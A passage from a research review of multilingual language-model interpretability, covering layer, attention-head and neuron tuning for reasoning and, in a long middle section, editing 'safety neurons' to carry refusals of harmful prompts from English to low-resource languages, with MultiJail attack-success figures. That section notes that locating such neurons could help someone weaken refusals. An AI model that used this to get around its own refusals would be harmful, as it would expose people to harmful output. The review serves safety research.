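| MetaMath 7B | 65.5 | 35.4 | 46.2 |
| QAlign 7B | 68.0 | 47.6 | 57.2 |
| SLAM 7B | 64.8 | 47.9 | 60.5 |
| MetaMath 13B | 68.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 |
| QAlign 13B | 69.2 | 55.7 | 62.6 |
| SLAM 13B | 71.2 | 56.9 | 62.7 |

SLAM roughly matched full two-stage training and closed 42% of the gap to MetaMath's English score in the smaller model and 58% in the larger one. Nearly nine-tenths of the smaller model's gain came from Bengali, Thai and Swahili, in which MetaMath had scored below 8%. The smaller model's German score didn't change, and its French and Spanish scores fell by about two points. SLAM seems mainly to have taught the model to read languages it could barely read before.

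Fan and colleagues support their choice of layers better than most of the earlier studies support their choice of neurons. Training random layers, all the layers, more or fewer of the early layers, or the attention parts gave lower average scores than training the chosen layers. But they graded only the last number in each response, and a model trained to turn other languages into English may well be reasoning in English.

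The paper reports that SLAM takes about a quarter of QAlign's training time in the smaller model and a twelfth in the larger. These figures leave out the training that produced MetaMath, which took 3.5 times as long as SLAM in the smaller model and 10 times as long in the larger. With that training included, SLAM takes slightly longer than QAlign in the smaller model and slightly less time in the larger, so it saves much time only if a good English mathematics model is already available.

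All of these experiments used Llama 2. In *MERLIN*, Uemura, Guzmán and colleagues (2025) later applied SLAM to the stronger Gemma 2 9B as a baseline for their own method. The MGSM average fell from 66.7 to 63.4 and the MSVAMP average from 76.5 to 72.0. On AfriMGSM, which has the same kind of problems in 16 African languages, the average rose from 19.8 to 39.0. Oromo rose from 9.6 to 45.6, but Swahili, which Gemma already handled fairly well, fell from 61.6 to 57.6. Uemura and colleagues describe the training data as a mix of English and translated text, so this isn't an exact repeat of the Llama 2 experiments. The results still fit the pattern in Llama 2, where SLAM helps most with languages the model can hardly read and can harm the others.

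The early layers are a poor target for getting answers in the user's language. *LinguaMap* (2026) fine-tuned only the last layers of a Qwen and a Bloom model, 3 to 5% of the weights. Both models then almost always answered in the right language, about as reliably as with full fine-tuning. Training randomly chosen layers didn't work. The paper also cites the middle layers' virtually unchanged vectors as evidence that the method leaves reasoning intact, but this result was guaranteed, because changing the last layers can't affect earlier ones when the input is the same.

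### Attention heads that pick the wrong fact

A multi-hop question requires a model to combine two or more facts. In *Bridging the Language Gap*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the capital of Anna Faris's country of citizenship. The model answered Washington when asked in English but Toronto when asked in Italian.

To find out where the Italian run went wrong, they estimated how much each neuron and attention head contributed to the difference between the two runs:

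effect ≈ gradient × (activation in English − activation in Italian)

The gradient measures how strongly the model's preference for Washington over Toronto responds to a small change in that activation. The researchers scaled the gradient so that an effect of 1 means a full return to the English preference. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.9 in English and 0.4 in Italian, and its gradient is 0.6. The effect is (0.9 − 0.4) × 0.6 = 0.3, so giving the neuron its English value during the Italian run should restore about 30% of the lost preference. The researchers then repeated the calculation backwards through the model to find which earlier parts fed into the important ones.

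Researchers found neurons in a language model that responded to the United States or to Washington in several languages, which suggests that the model stores such facts once rather than separately for each language. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) supports this. It used English prompts to find neurons for particular kinds of fact, and switching those neurons off lowered accuracy in nearly all of the five other languages tested.

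Seven of the ten most important attention heads were also common to English, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic. But in the Anna Faris example, a head that attended to the neurons for America in English attended to those for Canada in Italian. When the researchers strengthened the America neurons tenfold and suppressed the Canada ones, the model answered Washington in Italian too. They conclude that the model has the knowledge but fails to retrieve it.

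They then trained only the 40 most important heads, less than 2% of the weights, on 2,000 questions that the model had answered correctly in English and incorrectly in Japanese. These are the results on new multi-hop questions, in percent:

| What was trained | Japanese | English | Mean of six other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 | 23.0 | 15.0 |
| All weights, supervised | 22.4 | 12.3 | 14.5 |
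| Preference training (DPO) | 24.1 | 15.5 | 14.7 |
| Bottom 100 heads | 17.1 | 26.7 | 16.2 |
| Top 40 heads | 20.3 | 27.4 | 16.9 |

The broader methods taught the model slightly more Japanese but sharply reduced its English score. Training the top 40 heads improved all eight languages. Training the bottom 100 heads, apparently those ranked least important, achieved about two-thirds of the same average gain, which is a problem for the explanation. Most of the benefit therefore came from training some attention heads on these questions, and choosing them by rank added the rest. Training the low-ranked heads may have helped because groups of seven heads in this model share key and value weights, so training an unimportant head can also change an important one.

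Sun and colleagues repeated the training in six other languages. Scores rose by 0.4 to 5.6 points in all 42 combinations of a training language and a different test language. With 1,000 questions per language, many of these gains could individually be due to chance, but a rise in every combination is hard to explain that way. Training on Arabic improved Vietnamese scores more than training on Vietnamese did.

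This is good evidence for a shared mechanism. It also means the training doesn't simply bring weaker languages up to the English level. Training on Japanese raised English performance by 4.4 points, so the gap between English and each of the six other languages grew. Only the gap between English and Japanese shrank, from 13.0 to 7.1 points.

The researchers also gave the Japanese-trained models twelve general tests in several languages. Scores fell by about 25 points on average after full fine-tuning, 23 after preference training and less than one after head tuning. The first two figures overstate the loss of knowledge, because the fully tuned model got only 6% on a four-option English exam, where guessing would get about 25%, so it must often have failed to give a valid answer. Head tuning lowered some scores in Japanese, the language it was meant to help, by 3.9 points on MMLU, 2.8 on the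 Belebele reading test and 2.6 on StrategyQA, which requires several steps of reasoning.

### Common heads and separate heads

In *Bridge Routing Heads*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) studied similar questions in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, using Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. They kept only questions for which the model could supply both facts separately, and looked for attention heads that carry the intermediate fact, such as the country, to the final answer.

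They found one pool of heads that matters in all five languages and another pool for each language. They compared the language-specific pools by Jaccard similarity, the number of heads in both pools divided by the number in either. It averaged 0.017 between languages in Llama and 0.057 in Qwen, and they conclude that the pools are almost entirely separate. But they had already removed the heads common to all five languages before choosing these pools, which lowers the overlap. Llama's figure is also close to the 0.02 expected from two random draws of 4% of the heads, the size of each pool before filtering. Overlap at chance level would occur if the pools were truly separate, but also if the ranking below the common pool were mostly noise.

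The evidence for the common pool of heads is stronger. Removing these heads harmed the model's predictions at least 39 times as much as removing random heads. Amplifying them while the model answered in another language, without any training, corrected its answers to up to 51.7% of the questions it had answered correctly only in English. This supports Sun and colleagues' view that some failures come from poor access to knowledge.

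Attention heads seem to matter for mathematics as well. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) switched off 25 "retrieval-transition" heads, and MGSM scores fell by 54 points in Llama 3.1 8B and by 17 in Qwen2.5-7B. Switching off 25 random heads had a negligible effect on average. Some of the failures were incoherent text, so the drop may not be entirely a loss of reasoning. Heads can also be specific to a language. *Focusing on Language* (2025) gave a model two conflicting descriptions of a person's profession, each in a different language, and changed which one the model relied on by strengthening or weakening language-specific heads.

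### Preference training without choosing neurons

In *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained two 7-billion-parameter mathematics models with LoRA without first choosing any neurons, then checked how the neurons had changed.

Their training method, MAPO, has a model write several solutions to a problem in a language such as Chinese. A separate translation model computes how probable each Chinese solution is as a translation of the model's own English solution, and preference training favors the more probable ones. The method therefore rewards agreement with the English reasoning and doesn't check whether the answer is right.

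They classified each neuron by counting how many of ten languages pushed its activation probability above a threshold. A neuron is language-specific if it passes the threshold in one language, language-related if it passes in two to nine, and general if it passes in all ten. This is stricter than LAPE, which can assign a neuron to several languages. They also measured activity on solutions to mathematics problems rather than on Wikipedia text.

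After training, the Mistral-based model had fewer language-specific neurons and more language-related and general ones. In one experiment with training data only in Chinese and German, those two languages lost an average of 37 specific neurons each and gained 232 related ones. The untrained languages changed almost as much, losing 36 and gaining 205. A related neuron counts once for every language it belongs to, so if 370 neurons across ten languages went from belonging to one language to belonging to six, that alone would produce changes of about this size.

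The MGSM scores of the same model improved in most languages, whether or not they were in the training data:

| Trained on | English | Trained languages | Seven other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and German | 75.6 → 75.2 | 60.4 → 65.4 | 54.5 → 61.4 |
| Swahili and Thai | 75.6 → 77.6 | 51.8 → 59.0 | 57.0 → 64.5 |

The untrained languages gained slightly more than the trained ones in both experiments. French rose by 12.4 points after training on Chinese and German, and by 13.6 after training on Swahili and Thai, while Japanese gained only about one point each time. On average across all nine languages, the first experiment closed 33% of the original gap to English and the second closed 38%. English barely changed, so the gap itself shrank, which didn't happen when Zhao's team tuned neurons on Wikipedia articles.

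Zhang and colleagues suggest that the other languages improved because they share more neurons with the trained ones. That's plausible, but they didn't test it by blocking the change in those neurons and repeating the training. The changes in neuron classes could be a side effect of the model solving problems more similarly across languages. Also, over 90% of the specific and related neurons were the same before and after training.

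If the explanation is right, though, training only the neurons most specific to a language could be counterproductive, because it would strengthen the part of the model that the successful training relied on less.

### Where the mathematics happens

Shomali, Victor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, looked for the weights that matter for mathematics in English, German, French and Hindi. They scored each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of its input, once on mathematics problems and once on general text. They counted a weight as mathematical if it ranked near the top on the mathematics problems but not on the general text.

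In three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the sets of weights for different languages overlapped much more than expected by chance in most layers, and most strongly in the middle ones. English had the largest set and Hindi the smallest. Setting these weights to zero hurt mathematics much more than reading. The damage grew roughly in proportion to the share of weights removed, so no small group of them seemed to be decisive.

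The overlap between English and Hindi was low, partly because their sets of mathematical weights differed in size. If English had 100 such weights and Hindi had 60, all of them among the English 100, the Jaccard similarity would be only 0.6 even though Hindi had none of its own.

Strengthening the weights had less effect than removing them. Multiplying them by 1.1 raised the smallest model's English accuracy from 34% by up to about three points, a relative gain of 9.7%. Shomali and colleagues read the corrected solutions and found that the gains came mostly from fixing arithmetic slips, while the reasoning stayed much the same. Larger models, which make fewer such slips, gained little, but the researchers also used a weaker factor of 1.01 for them.

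A different kind of evidence comes from Tran, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Language Understanding and Reasoning Structures in Cross-lingual Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They prompted Llama 3.1 to simulate several experts, each reasoning in their own language, and set LAPE neurons for one language to zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then judged how logically sound the reasoning was. The table shows what happened to reasoning in a language on MGSM when that language's own neurons were off:

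| Language | Soundness, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Soundness, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | +0.9% | −1.6 points | +2.5% | −0.7 points |
| Spanish | +1.3% | −5.3 points | −3.9% | −2.5 points |
| French | −24.1% | −7.3 points | −2.8% | −1.3 points |
| Japanese | −27.4% | −7.6 points | −1.0% | −0.3 points |
| Chinese | −2.5% | −3.1 points | −5.8% | −2.3 points |

Switching off random neurons in the smaller model changed accuracy by at most about one point. Across both models and a second test of common sense, soundness fell on average by 8.3% in the language whose neurons were switched off and by 1.6% in the others. Tran and colleagues conclude that the model has separate reasoning structures for different languages.

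Some results differed from the averages. Switching off the French neurons lowered soundness in other languages by 10.0%, and switching off the Chinese neurons harmed performance in other languages more than in Chinese. The effects on mathematics were also much weaker in the larger model.

The conclusion assumes that these neurons do reasoning because they lie in layers where the logit lens shows mostly English. But their position doesn't show what they do, and they may just help the model write in a given language, such as Japanese. A badly written step gives the model a worse basis for the next one, so soundness and accuracy would both fall even if all languages used the same reasoning mechanisms.

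### Choosing what to train

The studies of shared and separate reasoning look at different parts of the task, so their evidence conflicts less than it seems to. Sun's team mostly tested short factual answers, while Tran's team had the model write long solutions in each language. A model could use some language-specific parts to read a question, mostly shared parts to solve it, and language-specific parts again to write each step. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* reports a result on LLaMA3-8B that is consistent with this. Switching off 1,000 of the neurons that move text into the shared space, about 0.2% of the total, sharply lowered the quality of answers.

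*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) suggests that languages may not all reach the shared part equally well. It cut off models' written reasoning early to test whether they had already worked out the answer internally. They had often done so on easier problems in well-supported languages, where the internal steps moved towards those for English. This ability was weak in poorly supported languages and largely disappeared on harder problems.

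The best target therefore depends on what is failing. If a model misreads Swahili questions, the early layers are a sensible place to train. If it retrieves the right facts but combines them wrongly, attention heads may be better, and if it solves the problem but answers in English, the last layers are the obvious choice. If it is weak at mathematics in every language, training the shared middle layers could help, but English would probably improve too, so the gap between English and other languages might stay the same.

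When languages rely on the same heads or weights, training in one language can help the others, as it did for Sun's and Zhang's teams, but a harmful change can spread just as easily. Separate parts for each language would limit the damage, but each language would need its own training. No study has trained neurons, heads and layers on the same data in the same model, so nobody knows which unit works best overall.

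### Adding new neurons where a language needs them

*NeuronMoE* (Li and Yanaka, 2026) uses language-specific neurons to decide where to add capacity to a model, and keeps the original weights frozen. It turns Llama-3.2-3B into a mixture of experts, in which a layer has several feed-forward blocks and a small router chooses which ones process each token.

They ranked neurons by average precision, the method of Kojima's team, and counted the distinct English and Greek neurons in each layer. A layer with the lowest count gets one expert and a layer with the highest gets six:

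experts = 1 + round(5 × (count − lowest) / (highest − lowest))

The first layer had 342 such neurons, the most of any layer, so it gets six experts. The second layer had 79 and the lowest count in any layer was 6, so the second layer gets 1 + round(1.09) = 2 experts. Most middle layers get one. The researchers trained the new experts on two billion tokens of Greek, then trained the router on Greek and a little English, Chinese and Spanish text.

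The comparison is with LayerMoE, which assigns experts according to how similar the languages' vectors are in each layer's attention part. Scores are in percent:

| Test | Greek, original | Greek, LayerMoE (84 experts) | Greek, NeuronMoE (49 experts) | English, original | English, NeuronMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, science questions | 31.9 | 37.5 | 35.0 | 51.1 | 50.2 |
| Belebele, reading | 65.2 | 67.3 | 64.6 | 74.1 | 75.1 |
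| HellaSwag, common sense | 43.4 | 52.4 | 50.5 | 76.3 | 76.5 |
| MMLU, knowledge | 41.2 | 44.1 | 43.7 | 56.5 | 56.5 |

English scores hardly changed. In Greek, NeuronMoE gained 3.0 points on average and the larger model, LayerMoE, gained 4.9, equal to about 16% and 26% of the original gap to English. The Greek reading score, however, fell slightly below the original. The paper's breakdown suggests that the expert counts include each layer's original block. If so, NeuronMoE added 21 new blocks and LayerMoE added 56, so NeuronMoE achieved about three-fifths of LayerMoE's gain with three-eighths as many new blocks.

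This doesn't show that counting neurons is the best way to place the experts, because no model with the same 49 experts spread evenly or at random was included for comparison. A version that placed them using only English neurons did worse in Greek, but it also had just 37 experts. After training, two of the three new blocks in the last layer contained no neurons strongly tied to Greek, so placement by neuron counts may still have added more blocks than Greek needed.

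In Turkish, Li and Yanaka's method trailed LayerMoE most on ARC, by about two points. In Greek, the gap was largest on reading, with ARC close behind. Li and Yanaka think the method lagged on ARC because they gave so few experts to the middle layers, which handle abstract reasoning. All four tests are multiple-choice, so they don't measure how the method would affect worked solutions in mathematics.

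## Carrying safety refusals from English to other languages

Refusing a harmful request is simpler than solving a mathematics problem, because the model only has to recognise the harm and decline. A small edit might therefore improve refusals more than reasoning, and refusals have plenty of room to improve outside English. *Who Transfers Safety?* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026; not the Zhang team that studied MAPO) tested Llama 3.1 8B on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts, each in ten languages. It reports the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful prompts for which a judge, here GPT-4o, decides that the answer did what the prompt asked, so lower is better. Before any further training, the model's rate was 10% in English, 30% in Korean and 66% in Bengali.

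### Recognising harm without refusing

When a model answers a harmful prompt in a language it handles less well, it may have failed to detect the harm, or detected it and answered anyway. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested this in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, using three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in ten well-supported languages but only 43.9% in six poorly supported ones, such as Swahili and Khmer.

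Using only the well-supported languages, the researchers subtracted the average internal vector for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. This gave them a direction v, scaled to length 1, and a harmfulness score for any prompt with vector h:

score = h · v

In the poorly supported languages, harmful prompts still usually scored higher than harmless ones, but scores were lower overall. Suppose a model refuses prompts that score above 5. If harmful prompts score 8 and harmless ones score 2 in English, but they score 4 and 1 in Swahili, the model can tell them apart in both languages but refuses the harmful ones only in English.

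Aziz and colleagues used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language to set a boundary between the two, then strengthened the signal in prompts that fell on the harmful side. Refusals of harmful prompts rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, and refusals of harmless ones from 9.8% to 12.7%. Many failures remained, and in Qwen2.5 most of them were prompts that the model still didn't refuse with the added signal.

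Other evidence suggests that the signal itself is sometimes missing. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured how much of the English difference between harmful and harmless prompts reappears in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. The share was under 10%, and sometimes slightly negative, in every combination of language and model except Swahili in Llama, where it was 27%. The two studies used different prompts and layers, and Aziz's direction came from ten languages instead of English alone, so they may partly be measuring different things.

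Models aren't always safest in English. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, ran MultiJail on 61 configurations of commercial models and found that 22 were less safe in English than in poorly supported languages, including all 16 configurations of Grok. Copying English behaviour into other languages would be a poor way to make those 22 safer.

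### Finding and training English safety neurons

Zhang and colleagues looked for neurons in the attention part of each layer and, as in PLND, ranked them by how much the output changes without them. For each language, they took the top 3% of neurons in each layer on 802 harmful prompts with refusals, and removed any that were also in the top 3% on 1,000 ordinary prompts:

safety neurons = top 3% on harmful prompts, minus top 3% on ordinary prompts

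shared safety neurons for Bengali = Bengali safety neurons that are also English safety neurons

Subtracting the ordinary set from the harmful one is a crude way to identify safety neurons. More than 90% of the neurons in the ordinary set were also in the harmful one, and a neuron counts as a safety neuron even if it falls just above the cutoff on harmful prompts and just below it on ordinary ones.

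The researchers then translated the 802 prompts and refusals into the other languages and fine-tuned the model on all the versions together, changing only the English safety neurons. Earlier studies tuned neurons tied to the language they wanted to improve. This one instead trained neurons tied to refusing, a behaviour the languages partly share, and left the Bengali-only neurons unchanged. The researchers hoped Bengali prompts would come to activate more of the trained neurons, and the number of shared neurons did rise after training.

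The evidence that the shared neurons act as a bridge between languages is weaker than the researchers suggest. When they tested how much refusals depended on the shared neurons, those neurons accounted for only about a sixth of the full sets' effect in Llama and just over a third in Qwen3. They also warn that locating such neurons could help someone weaken a model's refusals.

The reported edit is also larger than expected. In Llama, the subtraction should leave about 0.16% of the attention neurons, which hold roughly 0.03% of the model's weights. But the paper reports training 0.51% of the weights, almost exactly the share held by the whole top 3%. Either the researchers counted the weights differently, or most of the trained neurons also matter for ordinary prompts.

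### Results and controls

These are attack success rates in percent, averaged over English, Chinese, Korean, Bengali, Afrikaans, Nepali and Thai:

| What was trained | Gemma 2 9B, MultiJail | Gemma 2 9B, AdvBench-x | Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | Qwen3-8B, AdvBench-x | Llama 3.1 8B, MultiJail | Llama 3.1 8B, AdvBench-x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.93 | 7.77 | 19.86 | 15.60 | 31.47 | 30.22 |
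| English safety neurons, English data only | 23.49 | 42.88 | 21.72 | 12.20 | 10.98 | 7.22 |
| Random neurons | 5.12 | 1.48 | 19.46 | 9.59 | 13.06 | 5.19 |
| All weights | 8.84 | 1.02 | 9.25 | 1.15 | 3.76 | 0.27 |
| English safety neurons | 1.59 | 0.33 | 8.75 | 1.13 | 2.22 | 0.22 |

AdvBench-x is another translated set of harmful requests. Training the English safety neurons gave the lowest rate in every column. In Llama, it cut the MultiJail rate from 31.47% to 2.22%. Training the same number of random neurons achieved 63% of that reduction, lowering the rate to 13.06%. The paper calls the gains from random neurons marginal, which is fair for Qwen3 on MultiJail but not for Llama.

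Bengali improved most. In Llama, its rate on MultiJail fell from 65.71% to 6.03%, while the English rate fell from 9.84% to 2.22%. The Bengali drop equals 107% of the original gap between the two languages, so Bengali ended below the original English rate. Training shrank that gap from 55.9 points to 3.8, a far larger change than in any of the reasoning studies.

With English data alone, Gemma's rate on AdvBench-x rose from 7.77% to 42.88%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that what the model learned stayed confined to English, but that would explain a lack of improvement better than a fivefold increase in harmful answers. Llama improved a great deal on the same English data. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, English was the best single language to train on, so the Gemma result may come from something particular to this setup. (*Multilingual Refusal Alignment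 for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) trained Llama 8B on eleven languages one at a time, and Latvian and Lithuanian transferred worst.)

The paper also compares its method with LoRA, but it reports the same two scores, 33.06% and 2.66%, for both Gemma and Llama. At least one pair is almost certainly a copying error, so only the Qwen3 comparison is usable. On Qwen3, LoRA barely changed the MultiJail rate.

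To test transfer, the researchers left one language at a time out of the training data. The table of these results swaps the two benchmark names for Llama's Korean and Bengali scores before training. The main table has the correct labels, since 65.71% is 207 of MultiJail's 315 prompts and 72.88% is 379 of AdvBench-x's 520. With the labels corrected, the Bengali rate on MultiJail fell from 65.71% to 15.23% without Bengali training data and to 6.03% with it, so most of the improvement transferred from other languages.

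### General ability and needless refusals

A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so these gains mean little unless it still answers ordinary questions. Zhang and colleagues tested Gemma and Qwen3 on MGSM and MMLU:

| What was trained | Gemma, MGSM | Gemma, MMLU | Qwen3, MGSM | Qwen3, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.65 | 79.04 | 55.11 | 84.96 |
| All weights | 23.86 | 12.88 | 52.33 | 79.72 |
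| LoRA | 55.44 | 77.92 | 56.23 | 78.40 |
| English safety neurons | 55.51 | 79.36 | 56.43 | 84.08 |

Neuron tuning changed the scores by less than 1.4 points. According to the main text, each score is an average over English, Chinese, Korean, Thai and Japanese, although the appendix also lists Bengali. A gain in one language could hide a loss in another, which only separate results for each language would show. The table has no row for Llama, the model whose refusals changed most.

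The paper's only evidence on needless refusals is a few examples. In one, the tuned Qwen3 gives a recipe for a dessert called a "Chocolate Bomb". These examples can't show how often the model refuses harmless requests, particularly in Bengali.

Editing safety features can also change the language a model answers in. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) edited safety-related sparse autoencoder features in three models. In Qwen2.5, replacing Vietnamese safety features with Chinese ones lowered the share of harmful responses by 4 percentage points, but the share of output lines in Vietnamese fell by 61 points. The same edit in Llama lowered harmful responses by 6.3 points and left the language almost unchanged. They also found that English safety features overlapped least with those of other languages, which casts some doubt on using English as the reference point.

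### Shared pathways

*Who Bridges Safety?* (Miao, Qiu and colleagues, August 2026) argues that safety depends on connections between neurons as well as on single neurons. The researchers searched the feed-forward part of the model and kept only safety neurons linked to another in the next layer. Two neurons count as linked if they tend to be active together much more on harmful prompts than on ordinary ones, or if changing the first alters the second more than changing a random neuron would. A shared pathway is a set of links found in both English and another language. As before, the researchers trained the full English set on translated refusals.

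These are attack success rates on MultiJail, in percent, averaged over twelve languages:

| What was trained | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.93 | 28.11 | 31.91 |
| Random pathways | 9.61 | 26.94 | 8.96 |
| All weights | 8.70 | 24.48 | 8.89 |
| LoRA | 2.54 | 24.90 | 5.94 |
| English safety pathways | 2.54 | 8.29 | 4.97 |

In Llama, random pathways achieved 85% of the reduction. LoRA matched the chosen pathways in Gemma and came close in Llama, so the chosen pathways beat LoRA by a large margin only in Qwen3. The Qwen3 figures warrant some caution because another table in the paper lists 15.17% for the untrained model over ten languages but the same 8.29% after training.

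English-only data helped Gemma, lowering its MultiJail rate from 12.32% to 3.87% over ten languages. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite, though the two teams trained different neurons.

Miao and colleagues also measured needless refusals with XSTest, a set of harmless English prompts that look dangerous. The refusal rate fell from 0.8% to 0.4% in Gemma and from 6.4% to 4.0% in Llama, but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen3, the model that choosing pathways had helped most. On ordinary multilingual exam questions, the refusal rate stayed below 0.6% in all three models. Average MGSM and exam scores in Llama and Qwen3 changed by at most 1.2 points.

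This paper's check on its judge matters for all of these studies, since each uses GPT-4o as the judge. Llama-Guard-3, a separate safety classifier, agreed with GPT-4o on 97% of the English answers but only 67% of the Bengali ones. The languages with the largest reported gains are therefore among those with the least reliable scores. The baseline is also uncertain, since the untrained Llama's attack success rate on AdvBench-x in Bengali is 72.88% in the earlier paper and 40.12% in this one.

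### The Safety Kernel

*Safety Kernel* (Xie, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) analyzed each of six languages separately instead of using English as the reference point. In each language, it selected the 5,000 feed-forward outputs whose activation rose most on harmful prompts compared with safe ones, adjusting for how much each output normally varies. The kernel is the set of outputs selected in all six languages, about 0.12% of those examined in Qwen3 and 0.15% in Llama. Refusals depended on the kernel almost as much as on the much larger sets for each language, which is better evidence for a shared mechanism than the first study had.

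They then trained with LoRA but let it change only the kernel's outputs. Here are the attack success rates on MultiJail and the MGSM scores, in percent:

| Outputs that LoRA could change | Qwen3, attack success | Qwen3, MGSM | Llama, attack success | Llama, MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 16.40 | 56.0 | 26.51 | 47.0 |
| All | 5.50 | 44.4 | 4.71 | 38.1 |
| English safety neurons, same number as the kernel | 8.31 | 45.0 | 6.77 | 43.9 |
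| Safety neurons of any of the six languages | 6.35 | 58.5 | 4.87 | 46.2 |
| Safety Kernel | 7.52 | 58.0 | 5.30 | 46.1 |

Ordinary LoRA gave the safest models but lowered their mathematics scores by about 9 to 12 points. The kernel avoided most of that loss and did better than an equal number of English safety neurons. The fourth row, which includes neurons that matter in only one language, did slightly better than the kernel on both measures. Using shared neurons may therefore help keep the edit small without being the reason it works. MMLU fell by less than a point with the kernel. Xie and colleagues report no test of needless refusals and no version trained on random neurons.

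The kernel also improved safety in five languages not used to find it, including Javanese and Russian. Their average attack success rate fell from 18.67% to 4.76% in Llama and from 14.41% to 8.95% in Qwen3.

The three studies share authors, so they aren't independent confirmations. Both later papers reprint the first method's MultiJail scores for Llama with only the Bengali rate changed, from 6.03% to 10.03%. The new figure may be a correction, but with the original figure, neither later method would beat the first on that test. A separate paper, *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, also attributes safety to a sparse set of neurons, but its method calculates the weight change directly instead of training.

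### Whose idea of harm

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method's reliance on English neurons could impose "anglocentric safety norms on diverse cultures". They respond that they focus on fundamental dangers, such as making weapons, self-harm and extreme violence, which most cultures judge alike. They add that exact translations let them compare languages without differences in content. They still recommend that people check the results for each culture.

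The reply holds for requests about weapons, but the prompts cover much more. One of the paper's examples of a malicious request, written in Afrikaans, asks for a joke about blondes. Even people in the same country disagree about whether a model should refuse that.

Translated English prompts can also miss harms that matter elsewhere. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of the field, describes research in which OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B recommended toxic products in Hausa and produced content that could amplify hate speech. When Oppong and colleagues had native speakers rewrite translated prompts in locally natural terms, the Hausa and Twi versions generally activated the English refusal direction less than the literal translations, though the Amharic versions activated it more in Qwen2.5. These differences were small compared with the drop in activation from changing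 language.

Taking the intersection of six languages doesn't fully answer the objection, because Xie and colleagues used parallel prompts, which would make a harm specific to one culture hard to capture. An intersection would also tend to exclude any neuron that responds to such a harm in only one language. Changing the training data addresses the problem more directly. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) generates paired examples for training and testing, and requires that translation and adaptation to the local setting preserve the harmful intent.

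## Damage to other languages

An edit meant for Latvian also changes the model for people who write to it in Lithuanian or French. The studies that reported gains from tuning neurons for a single language checked for harm only in English. The best evidence on other languages comes from experiments that switch neurons off and from experiments that train every weight.

### How an edit spreads

Related languages often share neurons, so tuning a model's Latvian neurons also changes many that it uses for Lithuanian. This could help both languages, but the training includes no test of whether it does.

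Some sentences are correct in two languages, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" in Spanish and Portuguese. Martins and Dunn collected 70 of these ambiguous sentences, and in most layers of Llama 3.2 1B the sentences' vectors fell between those of ordinary Spanish and ordinary Portuguese sentences. Without more context, the model receives the same tokens whichever language the writer had in mind, so an edit that changes how it processes such a sentence as Spanish must also change how it processes it as Portuguese.

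Other weights matter for every language. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (Cui, Sun and colleagues, 2026) looks for them by multiplying each weight by its training gradient in English, Chinese and French. Zeroing about 1% of the weights, chosen for their importance across languages, raised Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity on English Wikipedia text from 6.75 to 3.8 million. Zeroing weights important mainly for one language did more selective damage. The team zeroed the same share of weights in every layer, so the result doesn't show that the shared weights are concentrated in the middle layers. But Ahuja and Blevins recovered the most reading comprehension by restoring the middle layers, so changes there seem particularly likely to affect all languages.

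Finally, an edit can change which language the model answers in. *One Model to Translate Them All?* fully fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to translate from English into a single language, then tested them on other languages. These scores are chrF, which measures how many short runs of characters an output has in common with a reference translation, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Trained to translate English into | German | French | Arabic | Ukrainian |
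|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 53.9 | 59.4 | 36.9 | 36.3 |
| German | 57.6 | 21.0 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| French | 20.9 | 64.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Arabic | 4.4 | 1.5 | 46.7 | 0.7 |
| Ukrainian | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 42.2 |
| All four | 57.3 | 65.6 | 46.1 | 42.1 |

The French model scored 20.9 when asked for German but only 0.7 when asked for Arabic. The simplest explanation is that it wrote French both times, since French shares nearly all its letters with German and none with Arabic. The copy trained on all four languages did well in each, so the model had enough capacity for them. The damage came from training on one language alone. Most neuron tuning also trains on one language, but it changes far fewer weights and uses much less text.

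*Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) reports that training can, but doesn't always, make a model worse at languages absent from the training data, and that aligning languages' internal representations can reduce this forgetting.

### Selective but not exclusive

Mondal and colleagues' perplexity matrix had already suggested that switching off one language's neurons harms others. Le and Li tried to find neurons that a language needs, rather than ones that are merely active in it. Their method, CRANE, starts with the model's output score for a text and passes it backwards through the layers, dividing it among the neurons so that the total stays the same. A neuron's portion is its relevance to that output. CRANE then computes

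kurtosis = mean of (R − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

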